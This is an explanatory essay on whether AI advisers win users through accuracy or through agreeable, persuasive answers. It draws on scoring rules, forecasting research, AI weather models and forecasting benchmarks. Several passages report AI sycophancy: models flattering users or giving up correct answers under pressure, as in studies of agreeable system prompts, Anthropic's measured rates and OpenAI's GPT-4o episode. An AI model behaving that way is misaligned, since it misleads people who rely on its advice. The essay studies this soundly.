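# Do accurate AI advisers win users, or do persuasive and agreeable ones?

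## What accuracy, comfort and adoption mean, and how each is measured

An AI adviser is a computer program that answers questions, makes forecasts or recommends what to do. The most familiar are chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text from vast amounts of existing text. Many AI advisers compete for users, and they often answer the same question differently. Suppose a café owner asks two assistants whether to open a second shop. The first works through the accounts and predicts that the new shop would run out of cash within a year. The second calls the plan bold and well timed, and predicts a profit by spring. Suppose also that the first assistant is right, but the owner can't know this yet. The first answer is more accurate and the second more comforting, and which assistant the owner goes back to next month is an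 empirical question.

### Accuracy and calibration

Accuracy is how often, or how closely, a system's answers match what is true or what later happens. Where questions have a settled answer, a simple percentage of correct answers will do. It will not do for forecasts that come as probabilities, because "70% likely" is neither right nor wrong when the event fails to occur. The usual measure for these is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

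- The forecast is 80% and the event happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- The forecast is 80% and the event does not happen: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

Lower is better. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 every time, which makes 0.25 a handy mark for knowing nothing. (Some authors add up the squared gaps for both possible outcomes, which doubles all of these numbers.)

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual frequency. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance will happen. But a well-calibrated forecaster may still not be very useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated and averages a Brier score of 0.21. A better forecaster says "90%" on a quarter of mornings and "10%" on the rest, and it rains on 90% of the first group of days and 10% of the second. This forecaster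 is equally well calibrated but averages 0.09, and the forecasts help people decide when to carry an umbrella.

The Brier score also penalizes forecasters for telling people what they want to hear. If a forecaster believes the probability is *q* but states *p*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The second term doesn't depend on what the forecaster says. The first term is the penalty for misstating a belief, and it is zero only when *p* equals *q*. A consultant who believes 40% but says 70% because the client already thinks so adds 0.09 to the expected score. Economists call it pandering when someone reports what the listener already believes in order to look competent or be liked. The penalty matters only if someone scores the forecasts.

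### Sycophancy and persuasiveness

Comfort is harder to measure. AI researchers most often call it sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or independent judgment. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) credits a narrower definition to Sharma and colleagues and describes it as popular in the field. It covers responses that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones, so it leaves out an assistant that praises the café owner's courage and says nothing false but never mentions the cash.

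In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) propose that an answer is sycophantic when three conditions hold. The user gives a cue, such as a belief or a hope, the answer shifts towards that cue, and the shift makes the answer less accurate, less critical of the premise, less well calibrated or more likely to omit alternatives. Warmth, agreement or an ordinary mistake is not enough on its own. An assistant is not sycophantic if it is kind about the owner's plan and still points out the shortfall, or if it changes its mind because the owner has produced a lease at half the rent.

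Sycophancy is hard to count because agreeing with a user who is right is also accurate. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) therefore separates agreement with false claims from agreement with true ones. It uses only questions that the model answers correctly when nobody has expressed a view, so that ignorance isn't counted as sycophancy. Many tests push back on a model's answer and count how often the model changes it, but *BASIL* (2025) points out that the pushback may contain real evidence, in which case changing the answer is reasonable. Counting only changes from right to wrong avoids this problem but requires knowing the right answer, and for much personal advice nobody does.

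*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested how instructions to be agreeable affect a model's accuracy. It compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user types anything. One version was told to put accuracy before agreement, one to be mildly agreeable and one to be strongly agreeable, while the default version had no added instruction either way. On 12,032 exam questions with no user opinion attached, all four scored between 53% and 54.4%. On questions where a user kept arguing for a wrong answer, final accuracy was 81.9% for the accuracy-first version, 59.6% for the default, 44.7% for the mildly agreeable version and 8.7% for the strongly agreeable one. An ordinary exam score therefore doesn't measure how accurate a model will be with a user who has firm opinions.

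Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, measured sycophancy in real conversations. Willison (2026) quotes its description of an automatic classifier that checked whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. The classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people sought personal guidance, including 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. This method needs no answer key, but it relies on one program to assess another.

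Persuasiveness is the degree to which an answer moves a person's beliefs or decisions towards the position it takes. Researchers usually measure it by asking for an opinion on a numerical scale before and after a conversation. It differs from sycophancy, since a flattering answer can leave people's views unchanged. Both persuasive and sycophantic answers can be true or false. The gloomy assistant may be right about the café but fail to persuade because it buries the shortfall in a table. A clearer version of the same answer would be both accurate and persuasive. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) points out that it is easier to measure whether one has persuaded someone than whether one has persuaded them of something true. A questionnaire is enough to measure persuasion, but checking whether people were persuaded of something true also requires knowing the truth.

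### Four things called adoption

The café owner could adopt an assistant in four senses: by rating its answer highly, by choosing it over the other one, by paying for it or returning to it, or by acting on its advice. An owner might do one of these without the others. For example, she might give the gloomy assistant one star and never open it again, but still take its advice not to sign the lease.

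Ratings are the easiest measure to collect. In PRISM, a public dataset built from a survey of 1,500 people and their conversations with AI models, participants wrote a question and rated answers from up to four models on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The top-rated model then continued the conversation, according to *PRISM-X* (2026). PRISM therefore records a choice as well as a rating, but the choice follows automatically from the rating, and the participant gives up nothing to make it. Subscription records and user counts measure payment and return visits, but these reflect price, brand and habit as well as the quality of the answers. To measure whether people act on advice, researchers have to observe what they do next. Naveed and Fain had participants draft an email unaided, get feedback from an assistant at least twice and then revise, and compared the drafts to see how much participants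 had changed after the advice. In the same project, they had other participants discuss policy with an assistant and rate the assistant, and recorded those participants' opinions before and after the discussion.

### What people say they want and what they choose

Stated preference is what people say they want, or how they rate a system. Revealed preference is what they choose when the choice has consequences for them. Stated preferences fairly clearly favour truthfulness. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed answers from the 1,500 PRISM participants, from 75 countries, who were asked to describe in two to five sentences how an AI model should always behave. Truthfulness came up in 49% of the answers, friendliness and care in 23%, and usefulness and politeness in 22% each. Some 18% objected to a model that is biased or tries to influence its users,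 and 18% asked for prudence, which includes admitting uncertainty and is about as close as most people come to requesting calibration. In a workplace survey, *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), respondents wanted "straight talker" qualities, including resistance to reflexive agreement, more from AI than from human colleagues (average ratings of 4.35 and 3.98).

I would be wrong to read the 49% as the share of people who care about truth.

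The figure reflects what came to mind first, in answers that averaged 40 words, and people may not mention truthfulness because they take it for granted. The participants were English-speaking crowdworkers. Two people who independently sorted a sample of the answers agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Participants also meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted facts backed by expert sources, some wanted every side of a question, and a few wanted unpopular claims that they thought others would censor.

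The ranking also depends on how people are asked. Truthfulness leads by a wide margin when they write freely. Before their conversations, the same participants also used a slider to rate the importance of listed attributes from 0 to 100, and several nearly tied. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reports averages of 89.6 for being helpful and relevant, 88.7 for being factual and informative and 86.8 for being well written.

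Chen and colleagues then compared these priorities with 29,347 ratings of actual answers. They call the ratings revealed preferences, a looser use of the term, since giving a rating doesn't commit anyone to anything. Among answers to the same question, length had the strongest association with ratings: an answer one standard deviation longer was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher out of 100. The study did not check whether the answers were true, so the data do not establish that people ask for truth but reward length. Its text measure of factual content counted numbers and capitalised words. Participants perceived longer answers as more factual and informative, and some of those answers may well have been. Participants who cared more about a given attribute also gave higher ratings to models that other participants saw as strong on it.

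The original PRISM paper, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), had already found only a weak link between people's stated priorities and the reasons they gave for particular choices. It suggests several reasons why this could happen even if the stated priorities were sincere. For example, someone who cares about safety may find none of the four answers safe, or may never raise a subject where safety matters.

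Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked the facts in a random sample of 50 PRISM conversations. Only 12 responses contained factual claims, and 9 of those had at least one error. In two cases the user picked the answer with the most mistakes. One participant, an expert on Italian comics, questioned a model until they caught it making something up. Another asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and mistook the correct answers for propaganda. The sample is far too small to show how common any of this is, but wanting the truth evidently doesn't help users much if they can't tell which answer is true.

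### Whether the user can find out

Economists sort goods by when the buyer can judge their quality. Buyers can judge a search good before they use it. For example, a firm that needs a transcription tool can look up whether it handles Welsh and what it costs per hour. Buyers judge an experience good by using it, as when they run a program written by a coding assistant and see whether it crashes. They cannot judge a credence good even after using it. Someone who follows an AI's advice on whether to leave a marriage, for example, cannot find out how the other choice would have turned out. In *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) credit the basic classification to Phillip Nelson in 1970 and the credence category to Michael Darby and Edi Karni in 1973.

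*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) points out that "credence good" has two meanings in the literature. In the first, customers can see how well off they end up but not whether they got what they needed. For example, a driver can tell that the car runs again but not whether it needed a new engine. In the second, quality remains expensive to judge even after purchase. The second meaning fits AI advice better, because checking (finding out, by test or by waiting, whether an answer was right) is usually too expensive or impossible.

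The same assistant can fall under all three headings, depending on the question. Nobody can judge a 70% forecast from a single event, but a few hundred such forecasts and their outcomes show quite well how calibrated the assistant is. A buyer who keeps records can therefore assess the assistant's probabilities, even though a casual user cannot.

Seeing a system's quality after use also doesn't guarantee that buyers learn what to expect from the next one. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) describes an experiment in which people decide whether to buy AI help of unknown quality. A good system brings a gain *u*<sub>H</sub>, a bad one brings a loss *u*<sub>L</sub> (a negative number), and every system has the same price *p*. If a share λ of the systems is bad, buying is profitable on average only when (1 − λ)*u*<sub>H</sub> + λ*u*<sub>L</sub> is greater than *p*.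 Buyers discover each system's quality after using it, but the market is so large that they learn almost nothing from this about the next system. Adoption in this experiment is a choice with payoffs, so it is a revealed preference in the strict sense.

### Whose choice it is

Three parties make the choices that matter: the user who reads the answer, the organisation that buys or builds on a system, and the company that trains the model. AI companies make similar distinctions. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* distinguishes Anthropic, the "operators" who build products on its models, and end users. OpenAI's (2025) rules for its models assign levels of authority to instructions from different sources.

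The user may see one answer at a time and judge it by how it reads. An organisation can test an adviser on a thousand cases with known answers, though it may care more about price or complaints from staff. It also writes the system prompt, and in Naveed and Fain's tests, changing that prompt was enough to lower accuracy under pressure from 81.9% to 8.7%. The company that trains the model decides what everyone else gets by default. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI conceded that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, a single default could not capture every preference.

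Users' tastes shape that default partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model is trained to predict which answer they will prefer. The company then adjusts the assistant to produce answers that this second model scores highly. The assistant learns to produce whatever the raters favour, whether truth, length or agreement, and it also learns errors that they did not notice.

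## Human forecasters: did buyers reward accuracy or confidence?

People base much of what they expect of AI advisers on the older market for predictions from consultants, pundits and stock pickers. Some good experiments support the usual view that customers in this market pay for confidence and get too little accuracy. In others, customers thought much less of a confident adviser once they learned that the adviser was wrong, so how much they reward confidence depends heavily on how easily they can discover errors.

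### Competing for buyers

*Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* (Radzevick and Moore, 2011) reports the experiments closest to a real market for advice. Moore described what appears to be the first of them at a conference in May 2009. Volunteers guessed people's weights from photographs and received cash for correct guesses. In each of eight rounds, they bought advice from one of four other volunteers, who stated their guesses as percentages across weight ranges. One adviser might put 70% on 170–179 pounds and 15% on each neighboring range, while another might put all 100% on 170–179. *We're Swayed by Confidence More than Expertise* (Ariely, 2009) explains that buyers saw each adviser's percentages before choosing, but not the weights they applied to, so they knew how sure an adviser was but not what the adviser had guessed.

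More confident advisers attracted more buyers from the start. As the game went on, advisers narrowed their ranges, which made their advice more precise but no more accurate. Buyers in the later rounds tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong, according to Isegoria's *People prefer confidence to expertise* (2009), a blog post that quotes a report of Moore's talk. But buyers' preference for confidence more than outweighed this tendency.

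Radzevick and Moore also ran the game without competition, giving each customer a single adviser whose advice they could buy or decline. Advisers still claimed more certainty than their accuracy justified, and this still helped them sell, but their advice no longer became more precise from round to round. In a third experiment the advisers varied in quality, and competition led to overconfidence there too. Radzevick and Moore put much of the blame on customers, who they said were "getting what they paid for".

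The buyers had some reason to favor confident advisers. They could judge advisers only by their confidence and, after a round or two, their records. Moore said that following the most confident person often makes sense, because people do give narrower ranges on subjects they know well. But the buyers were too forgiving of mistakes. A single miss refutes a claim of 100%, whereas a 70% forecast allows for one.

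Customers are only part of the explanation. In *Strategically Overconfident (To a Fault)*, Van Zant (2021) found across four experiments and a survey of professional advisers that people were more overconfident when giving advice than when making the same kind of judgment in private, even after recipients had punished them for overconfidence. Advisers inflated their confidence when they expected others to assess their competence and when looking competent served their interests, not because they were deceiving themselves or trying to be helpful. If customers start to demand accuracy, human advisers may therefore be slow to provide it.

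### Famous experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied experts outside the laboratory for almost 20 years and reported the results in his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). There were 284 experts, according to Reason's *Expert Predictions Often Aren't*, and together they made about 28,000 predictions about politics and economics. A typical question, as Collins describes it in *Expert Political judgment*, offered three outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. The expert rated the likelihood of each from 0 to 10, with the three ratings adding up to 10. Tetlock then waited to see what happened.

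The experts were often only slightly more accurate than chance and usually lost to simple algorithms that extrapolated from the past. The University of Pennsylvania's *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment* adds that those with the biggest media profiles tended to do worse than their lesser-known colleagues. Menand's *Everybody's an Expert* quotes Tetlock as writing that "experts in demand" were also more overconfident than less prominent colleagues.

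Tetlock thinks the media encourage this. In the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, he said that an expert who wants a lot of attention should not be diffident. He also recalled that the best political experts had given Hillary Clinton about a 70% chance of winning the US presidency, while the most overconfident had said 95% or 98%. Clinton lost, so those forecasts score 0.49, 0.90 and 0.96 on the Brier scale. A single election can't establish who is the better forecaster, but it shows how much more the Brier scale penalizes overconfident forecasts when they are wrong.

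Tetlock's finding is weaker evidence about customers than it may appear. It is a correlation, so producers may book overconfident people, or fame may make people overconfident. It also describes the choices of editors and producers, who need an audience more than a good forecast. Viewers who wanted the most accurate pundit had no way to identify one because, as Tetlock wrote in The Jerusalem Post's *the problem with punditry*, until recently nobody was tracking pundits' accuracy. Tetlock's later work did identify some unusually good forecasters, known as superforecasters, and *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) uses them as a benchmark for AI.

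### When customers can check

People sometimes prefer an overconfident adviser even when they can see how the forecasts turned out. Wake Forest University (2001) described experiments in which college students compared two stock advisers, one of whom was more confident than the other that a given stock would rise. Two thirds said they would rather hire the overconfident one. In what appears to be the published version (Price and Stone, 2004), the students also learned how each stock had performed. *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) explains that both advisers always predicted the same direction and were right on 18 of 24 stocks, but the overconfident adviser added 15 percentage points of confidence.

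A simplified example helps explain the students' preference. Suppose two advisers both predict the right direction for 18 of 24 stocks, but one always states 75% confidence and the other 90%. The first is perfectly calibrated. The second is closer to the truth on the 18 correct calls, but so much further off on the other six that their average Brier score is worse, at 0.21 against 0.19. A client who picks whichever adviser was closer on more stocks will therefore hire the less accurate one, even with complete records.

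Confident witnesses can lose credibility when people learn of their errors. In an experiment from Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues' *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), as summarised by the British Psychological Society, two witnesses gave evidence about a car accident, and participants at first found the confident one more credible. When participants learned that both witnesses had made a mistake about what they had been doing earlier that day, they found the unconfident one more credible. Tenney, Spellman and MacCoun (2008) later had participants choose between two witnesses who contradicted each other, and credibility again depended on whether a witness's confidence matched what the witness got right. These cases were hypothetical, and participants lost nothing by believing the wrong person.

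Sah and colleagues asked 184 people, mostly students, to estimate weights from photographs of heads and shoulders, with better estimates earning more tickets in a lottery for $100 prizes. Each participant had one fictional adviser, who was either very confident (95% on average) or unsure (30%). The adviser was either right or wrong about all of the first five photographs, and participants saw the correct weight after each one. Confidence raised the average credibility rating of accurate advisers from 3.67 to 4.00 and lowered that of inaccurate advisers from 2.84 to 2.23.

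The researchers also measured how far participants moved towards the advice. Someone who guesses 150 pounds, hears 170 and settles on 165 has moved three quarters of the way and scores 0.75. Participants scored 0.84 with accurate advisers and 0.54 with inaccurate ones. The advisers' confidence made no significant difference.

A follow-up with 377 people varied how easily they could check. One group learned for free after each photograph whether the adviser had been right. Another never learned, and a third could find out by paying one lottery ticket per photograph. The scores show how far participants moved towards the advice:

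| Feedback on the adviser | Confident | Unsure | Accurate | Inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| For one lottery ticket | 0.77 | 0.54 | no significant difference | no significant difference |

With free feedback, accuracy mattered, and the gap between confident and unsure advisers was small enough to be chance. Without feedback, only confidence mattered, since participants had nothing else to go on. Participants rated a confident adviser with no known record much less credible than one they had seen get everything right (3.54 against 4.41), but they followed the two about equally, with scores of 0.89 and 0.84.

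The group that could pay for feedback is the most interesting, because most real customers can check an adviser if they take the trouble. Only 44% of this group ever did. Confidence also put people off checking: 35% of those with a confident adviser bought feedback at least once, compared with 53% of those with an unsure one. The advisers who most needed checking, the confident and wrong ones, therefore got less of it than unsure advisers did. Those who never paid moved 0.83 of the way towards a confident adviser and 0.42 towards an unsure one, while among those who paid, confidence made no difference. (People chose for themselves whether to pay, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.)

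Participants were sometimes sensible not to pay for feedback. They could win at most two tickets on a photograph, so feedback cost at least half the prize. It also arrived after their final estimate for that photograph, so it could help only with later ones and was worthless on the last. The experiment shows that charging for feedback helps confident advisers, but it doesn't show that people check less than they should.

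### Whether people dislike uncertainty

Expressing uncertainty does not necessarily seem to put a well-calibrated adviser at a disadvantage. In the 11 studies in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018), 4,806 participants forecast uncertain events with the help of advice. They thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but did not mind those who gave a range, stated a numerical probability or called one event more likely than another. When choosing between two advisers, they were more likely to pick the one who gave uncertain advice. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, one exception was that people disliked it when an adviser who otherwise seemed confident added "probably".

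An adviser can sound confident and still admit that the outcome is uncertain. "There is a 70% chance of rain" is a firm statement about an uncertain event, whereas "I'm not sure, but it might rain" makes listeners doubt the speaker.

The same researchers then measured whether people follow such advice as well as whether they like it. Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice…*, ran 12 studies with 17,615 participants. Most participants were sports fans who predicted scores and could earn a bonus for accuracy. After making a prediction, they saw an adviser's, and in most studies they chose which of the two would determine their bonus. Half the participants saw only a best guess, for example that two American football teams would score 45 points in total. The rest saw the same guess plus a 75% chance that the total would fall between 30 and 60. In 11 of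 the 12 studies, people who saw the range relied on the advice more, although the difference was not always statistically significant. This held for good and bad advice, and whether or not participants knew the adviser's past performance.

These results are compatible with those of Radzevick and Moore, whose buyers compared four advisers on confidence alone. In that comparison, an adviser who gave a wide spread had less to offer. The 2023 studies added a range to the same best guess, so people who saw the range had more information. They were also choosing between the advice and their own prediction, not between rival advisers. Neither set of experiments quite matches someone with two AI assistants open, who can read both answers in full and compare them.

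Some customers may see moderate confidence as a sign of skill. In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, a 2025 paper, people who tend to think reflectively judged moderately confident advisers to be more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation was close to certain. Advisers also seemed more expert when their confidence varied from one prediction to the next. This is a reasonable way to judge, because if two rain forecasters are equally well calibrated, the one whose probabilities vary is more useful.

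### A formula or a person

Customers have long been able to choose a formula over a human forecaster. In 10 of the 12 studies from 2023, the adviser was in fact a statistical model. Two influential papers seem to reach opposite conclusions about how people choose between a formula and a human.

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey ran five experiments that compared a statistical model with a human forecaster, who was either the participant or someone else. In some, participants used details from MBA students' applications to predict how well the students would do. In others, they estimated how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. Participants first watched the model, the human, both or neither make forecasts, then chose whose future forecasts would determine their pay. The model was the better forecaster, but people who had watched it perform were less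 likely to choose it than people who had not, even if they had seen it beat the human. Participants lost confidence in the model faster than in the person after seeing them make the same mistake.

Logg, Minson and Moore reported the reverse in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). In one experiment, people guessed a weight from a photograph, received advice and revised their guess. Everyone received the same advice, but some were told it came from an algorithm and others that it came from other people. Those who were told it came from an algorithm moved their guesses 45% of the way towards it, compared with 30% for the others. Participants also relied more on algorithms when predicting song popularity and romantic attraction. The preference weakened when the alternative was the participant's own estimate. Professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on the algorithm less than lay people did,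 which made them less accurate.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg and her colleagues measured how much people trust an algorithm before they know its record. Dietvorst and his colleagues found that trust falls once people see an algorithm make mistakes. Together, the findings suggest that people may be willing to follow an algorithm at first but abandon it too readily.

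This qualifies the encouraging result from Sah and colleagues, whose accurate adviser was right five times out of five. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster of uncertain events is sometimes wrong. Free feedback helps such a forecaster only if customers compare error rates rather than reject a forecaster for any single miss, and many of the participants who had watched both the model and the human didn't make that comparison.

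*AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (Qin and colleagues, 2025) pooled 163 studies of when people prefer AI to humans. People tended to prefer AI when they thought it more capable than a human at the task and saw no need for the decision to account for their individual circumstances, as in fraud detection. When either condition failed, as it often does in therapy, they tended to prefer a human. Both conditions depend on what people believe, so a more accurate system benefits from them only if people can find out that it is more accurate.

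## AI forecasts of weather and world events: who uses them

Meteorologists can find out which of two systems is more accurate sooner than almost anyone else who relies on forecasts. They can check next-day temperature forecasts against thermometers in thousands of places. Forecasts of elections, wars and interest rates can also be checked, but there are far fewer of them and the wait is often months or years. AI systems now do well at both kinds of forecasting. Weather agencies run AI weather models every day, but it is much less clear who acts on AI forecasts of world events.

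### How meteorologists measure skill

A traditional weather model divides the atmosphere into a grid and uses the equations of physics to calculate how each part will change. A learned model finds patterns in decades of past weather and uses them to predict the next state of the atmosphere from the current one. Forecasters usually run either kind many times with small variations to produce a set of forecasts called an ensemble. If 40 of 50 runs predict rain in Paris on Thursday, the raw forecast is an 80% chance of rain.

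The Brier score works for rain, which either falls or doesn't. For quantities such as temperature, meteorologists use a relative of it called the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). It takes every possible temperature *x* in turn, works out the squared gap for the question "will it be *x* or colder?", and adds up the results:

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*x*) − 1[*y* ≤ *x*])² d*x*

Here *F*(*x*) is the forecast probability of a temperature of *x* or lower, *y* is the observed temperature, and the bracketed term is 1 if *y* is at or below *x* and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. When the forecast is a single number, the CRPS is the size of the error.

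The CRPS, like the Brier score, rewards forecasters for being honest about their uncertainty. Suppose tomorrow's temperature will be either 10°C or 14°C, depending on when a cold front arrives. On the CRPS, where lower is better, a forecast of 12°C scores 2 whichever temperature occurs, while a forecast that gives each a 50% chance scores 1.

Some years are easier to forecast than others, so meteorologists also compare a system's forecasts with a fixed reference forecast for the same days. For hurricanes, they measure the distance between the storm's predicted and actual positions and, separately, the error in its predicted strength.

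### What the learned models gained

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) is an intergovernmental organisation that supplies forecasts to national weather services. On 25 February 2025 it began running a machine-learning model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), alongside its physics-based Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). An ensemble version followed on 1 July. At the launch, ECMWF (2025) reported gains of up to 20% over physics-based models and said that making a forecast took roughly a thousandth of the energy.

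Routine scoring has since confirmed most of this. *Forecast performance 2025* (Haiden and Chevallier) reports that the learned models typically had errors 5–15% lower than the physics-based ones in the medium range, which extends to about two weeks ahead. Rain forecasts improved by about 10%, so a learned model's rain forecast for five days ahead is about as good as a physics-based forecast for four to four and a half days ahead.

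ECMWF built both systems, so its enthusiasm is weak evidence that accuracy wins over outsiders. The views of its member countries' weather services are stronger evidence, since those services have to use the forecasts. Their representatives sit on a technical committee, which reviewed the error statistics in October 2025 and used them to decide how far to trust the system. According to Haiden and Chevallier, the committee noted that the learned models led on many measures and were "less jumpy", meaning the forecast for a given day changed less from one run to the next. It also noted weaknesses, including a small drop in the learned model's skill over the previous 12 months, and welcomed the verification data that ECMWF had published to help users build trust.

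The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) put three AI-based weather systems into operation in December 2025. One makes single forecasts, another makes ensembles, and the third combines the AI ensemble with NOAA's existing physics-based one. According to insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025), early results suggested that the AI ensemble extended useful forecasts by 18 to 24 hours. A 16-day forecast from the single-forecast model takes about 40 minutes and uses 0.3% of the computing power its traditional counterpart needs, although TechSpot notes that such figures leave out the energy used in training.

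NOAA quotes its administrator praising the new models for faster delivery and lower cost as well as better storm tracks. A learned model that was only as accurate as the old one would still have been attractive, because it would have used 0.3% as much computing.

### Why the physics-based models stayed

Both agencies kept their physics-based models, which cost far more to run than the learned ones, so cost did not decide which models they use. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* describes the physics-based system as "indispensable" for fine detail and for processes that link the atmosphere with the rest of the Earth system. The physics-based model's grid points are about 9 km apart, compared with 31 km for the learned model. The learned model is much better at predicting where a tropical cyclone will go but tends to underestimate its strength, which is a serious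 flaw for people deciding whether to evacuate. When ECMWF launched the learned ensemble, it reported improvements of up to 25% on some measures but worse forecasts for conditions high in the atmosphere.

The learned models also depend on the physics-based one. Every forecast needs a starting picture of the whole atmosphere, and observations are too patchy to supply it. ECMWF fills the gaps by combining data from satellites, weather stations and aircraft with a recent short-range forecast. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a trial of AI forecasts made directly from observations, which would remove this step.

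Combining AI and physics-based models can also be more accurate than using either alone. In NOAA's initial tests, the hybrid ensemble consistently outperformed both the AI-only and the physics-only versions. This can happen even when one model is clearly worse, because some of the errors cancel out if the two models make different ones.

The agencies are still investing in both physics-based and learned systems. According to ECMWF, on 12 May 2026 it upgraded its two systems together and stopped running several experimental AI models from outside developers. The new learned version adds ocean waves, more information about the land surface and more levels of the stratosphere (Clare, Hahner and colleagues, *Implementation of AIFS v2*). On 4 December ECMWF announced experimental AI forecasts up to six weeks ahead (Snell, 2026, *AIFS-SUBS*).

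### Hurricane forecasters and an outside model

The US National Hurricane Center is a better test of whether accuracy wins users, because it adopted someone else's model. Its forecasters write the official forecasts themselves, using many computer models as guidance. In 2025 these included one from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. According to a National Weather Service question-and-answer page, the Center and its partners tested the new AI tools before using them for operational decisions, and forecasters brought them in as guidance during the season as they gained experience.

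heise online's *AI beats meteorologists* reports that DeepMind's five-day forecasts of storm position in 2025 were off by about 165 nautical miles, compared with 360 for NOAA's traditional global model, and that DeepMind also beat the National Hurricane Center's human forecasters. The Center's own review was more restrained, finding that official forecasts outperformed most models, with DeepMind slightly better at short range. DeepMind's lead seems to have continued in 2026. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) cites figures from a former branch chief at the Center that show DeepMind ahead of every other public model, and of the official track forecasts, across the Atlantic and Pacific up to early September.

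In October, Hurricane Isaias struck near Destin, Florida. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that conventional models at first forecast a track towards Louisiana, while DeepMind's pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the start. One storm is weak evidence that DeepMind's forecasts are more accurate in general, but forecasters tend to remember such cases.

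New weather models usually take years to refine. Forecasters used this one in official forecasts in its first season, without any need for flattery or persuasion. They kept using it even though they saw it make mistakes all season. In the algorithm-aversion experiments, people who had watched a statistical model make errors tended to abandon it, even when it was better than the human. Professional forecasters probably didn't react this way because they compare average errors across many storms and rival models, all of which are sometimes wrong.

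### World events: level with the best humans

AI forecasts of world events have improved about as quickly, but the evidence is harder to interpret. The best-known comparison is ForecastBench, a continuously updated test from the Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Philip Tetlock. Half of its questions are "dataset" questions, which a program generates from statistics such as share prices or records of armed conflict. The other half are "market" questions, taken from sites where people bet on or forecast events.

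The scores use an index on which 100 is perfect and answering 50% to every question scores 50. (The index is 100 × (1 − √B), where B is a Brier score adjusted for question difficulty.) Harford reports that by the autumn of 2026 the typical superforecaster scored 68.9 and the best specialised AI systems 68.8. Ordinary people averaged 62.8, and general-purpose language models with no special tuning scored just over 61. Harford points out that all of them are a good deal closer to random guessing than to perfection.

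The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, statistically compares superforecasters with the leading AI systems, from xAI, Google DeepMind and the forecasting company Cassi AI. The p-values ranged from 0.14 to 0.41. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the AI system and the superforecasters were equally good, so none of these gaps was large enough to rule out a tie. Cassi's system became the first named AI to rank above the superforecasters on market questions, which the Institute considers the better test of judgment.

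The main caveat is that the superforecasters, who made their predictions in July 2024, answered different questions from the current AI systems. The Institute adjusts for this statistically but concedes that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

The forecasting website Metaculus runs contests in which people and AI bots answer the same questions at the same time. In its Spring 2026 Cup, which had about fifty questions, humans came first and second and a bot from the company Preseen came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that a bot called Laertes led the interim standings of the Summer Cup on 20 August, and that bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, a skilled human forecaster, works with Preseen. A year earlier, he had written that language models couldn't compete with the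 best humans.

Metaculus also runs FutureEval, a more controlled comparison between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals won by 20.03 points per question on Metaculus's scale, where zero is a tie. In spring 2026, when 173 bots competed on 297 scored questions, Metaculus estimated the professionals' lead at 1.25 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a deficit of 2.37 to a lead of 4.87.

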